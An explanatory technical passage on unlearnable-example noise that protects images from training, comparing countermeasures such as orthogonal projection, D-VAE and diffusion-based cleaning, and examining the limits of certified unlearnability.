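Orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed in 2023, targets noise that a linear classifier can learn. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the perturbed images, which gives one weight vector per class, then removes the component of every image along those vectors and trains a normal network on what remains. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and ten classes, so the step removes ten directions out of 3,072.

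Cai and colleagues compared projection with two other countermeasures designed for unlearnable examples. All the figures are clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | No countermeasure | Orthogonal projection | AN-SDA | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 90.16% | 92.76% | 93.29% |
| Error-minimising | 10.16% | 65.17% | 88.01% | 91.42% |
| Linearly separable patches | 13.54% | 87.99% | 64.34% | 91.20% |
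| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 13.03% | 80.20% | 91.77% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.56% | 87.94% | 78.83% | 88.95% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.50% | 25.07% | 12.23% |

Projection works well when a linear classifier can separate the noise by class, and fails on autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can't separate. It also recovers little accuracy against adversarial poisoning, where a linear classifier fits the poisoned images only slightly more easily than clean ones.

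For the same reason, adversarial poisoning is harder to detect. A trainer could fit a linear classifier to the pixels of a scraped collection and treat an unusually high score as a sign of tampering. But adversarial poisoning raises the score only slightly, so the trainer would need clean images of the same kind for comparison.

Detecting the protected images doesn't help the trainer much by itself, since discarding them is what the protector wanted. Detection is more useful for choosing the right countermeasure, or for filtering a mix of clean and protected images when the noise would harm training.

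### Rebuilding the images

D-VAE, in the table above, rebuilds each picture with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the picture into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. The code has room for the objects in the picture but not for much faint noise. D-VAE brought accuracy to within five points of clean training for every kind of noise in the table except FUSE, so it did better than adversarial training and avoided that method's heavy loss of accuracy. However, the table does not include error-maximising noise.

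Diffusion models offer a stronger version of the same idea. These image generators learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. To clean a protected image, the trainer adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove all of it. For example, the noise might have a standard deviation of 25 levels, about three times the largest change the 8/255 budget allows. The model fills in what a natural picture would have there, rather than restoring the protector's pattern. Too much random noise would erase the object as well, so the method works best when the perturbation is small. Zhang, Xia and colleagues list DiffPure, an early method of this kind, among the steps that can remove protective noise.

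*BridgePure* (2024) assumes the trainer has some clean images paired with their protected copies. The trainer could collect these by uploading a small set of their own pictures to a public protection tool. They use the pairs to train a diffusion model that maps protected images back to clean ones, then apply it to protected images whose originals were not in the training pairs.

Keeping the tool private prevents this, but a trainer can get pairs of clean and perturbed images in other ways. If a photo site showed clean pictures for years and then replaced them with perturbed versions, anyone with an old scrape would have both copies. The social media company that Fowl and colleagues describe would have this problem unless it had perturbed its users' photos from the start.

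Protectors have begun to use diffusion models too. Instead of adding noise to an image's pixels, *DiffUE* (2026) changes its semantic code, the part of a diffusion autoencoder's representation that describes the image's content. *DiffUE* reports that the images look natural and stay unlearnable when a trainer uses advanced relearning strategies. Changes to the content are harder to filter out than added noise, because there is no clean picture underneath to recover. But the owner then publishes a picture with slightly different content, which a photographer might not accept.

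### The protector moves first and only once

Radiya-Dixit, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the trainer has a built-in advantage, because the trainer can wait, while noise added once has to work against every model trained later, including models built to resist it. They tested the face-protection tools Fawkes and LowKey and found that newer recognition methods could defeat the protection on photos collected earlier.

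"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" concludes that there can be no arms race in the usual sense, because the protector's improvements help only photos that haven't yet been released. The history of adversarial poisoning supports this. Trainers could already use adversarial training against it in mid-2021. Compression and projection followed in 2023, and diffusion-based cleaning has improved since then. All of these methods work on images that were protected and released in 2021.

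New general-purpose models can also make the protected images unnecessary. Cai and colleagues tested CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures paired with captions. It correctly classified 79.21% of CIFAR-10 test pictures without any training on that dataset. Fine-tuning raised this to 90.52% on clean images, 90.19% on error-minimising images and 86.24% on FUSE images, so the model improved even with the strongest noise they tested.

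Temporary protection may still be worth having against trainers who need the data soon. A company that scrapes a rival's pictures to launch a product this year gains little from a cleaning method that appears in three years. Temporary protection is less useful for faces, which change so slowly that a recognition company can use an old photo for decades. Liu, Chen and Zhang, who design such noise themselves, accept that because the pictures stay recognisable, "there will always be ways for models to relearn from them".

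### What certified unlearnability guarantees

A protector who can't revise its images would like a guarantee that covers unknown trainers. The closest attempt so far is certified learnability, from *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025). It gives an upper limit on clean accuracy for a defined set of networks.

1. Train a surrogate on the perturbed images and call its weights $\hat\theta$.
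2. Make many noisy copies of the surrogate by adding random normal noise, with standard deviation σ, to every weight.
3. Measure each copy's accuracy on clean images and sort the results.
4. Read off the limit from the inequality

$$Q_q(\hat\theta+\upsilon)\;\le\;Q_{q'}(\hat\theta),\qquad q'=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \|\upsilon\|_2\le\eta$$

Here $Q_q(\theta)$ is the accuracy that a share $q$ of the noisy copies of θ score at or below, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift υ moves the surrogate's weights a total distance of at most η.

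Suppose $q$ is 0.5 and η equals σ, so $q'$ is 0.84. If 84% of the surrogate's noisy copies score 15% or less, then at least half the noisy copies of any network within distance σ of the surrogate also score 15% or less. The protector can test a limited number of copies, so this limit holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

The guarantee covers very little of what a trainer might do, because it applies only to networks with the surrogate's architecture and nearly the same weights. In a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, the random noise alone moves the weights by a distance of about 3,300σ, so a shift of σ is tiny by comparison. A trainer who starts from different random weights will end up much further away. Zhang, Xia and colleagues note that nobody knows how to make training end inside the certified set without controlling the training.

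The limit also covers only a share of the noisy copies, so a few accurate networks can exist inside the certified region. When σ is large, the noise ruins any network, whatever its training data, so the limit can be low even if the protection is weak. Zhang, Xia and colleagues warn that certified learnability can be far below the accuracy a trainer could reach.

The protection from Wang, Xue and colleagues' noise depends heavily on the model's architecture. When trained with augmentation on CIFAR-10 images carrying this noise, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 stayed at about 10% accuracy, while a small vision transformer reached about 75%, close to the 77.57% it reached on clean images. Cai and colleagues measured only 20.07% for a transformer trained on the same kind of noise, so the training routine matters as well. The certificate covers neither the transformer nor the training routine.

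Calling training examples "provably" unlearnable may not guarantee that a network trained on them will perform poorly. The proof in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* concerns the estimated ambiguity of the training images and sets no limit on the accuracy of a trained network.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also found direct evidence that, for error-maximising noise, networks that perform well on clean data have weights close to those of networks that perform badly. They took networks trained on six kinds of perturbed data and adjusted the weights by gradient descent, keeping them within a fixed distance of their starting values. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose substantially as they increased this distance, and adversarial poisoning was among the methods that lost most of their effect. This fits the earlier finding that retraining only the last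 layer recovers about 70% accuracy. A certificate based on nearby weights would therefore be especially hard to obtain for this kind of noise.
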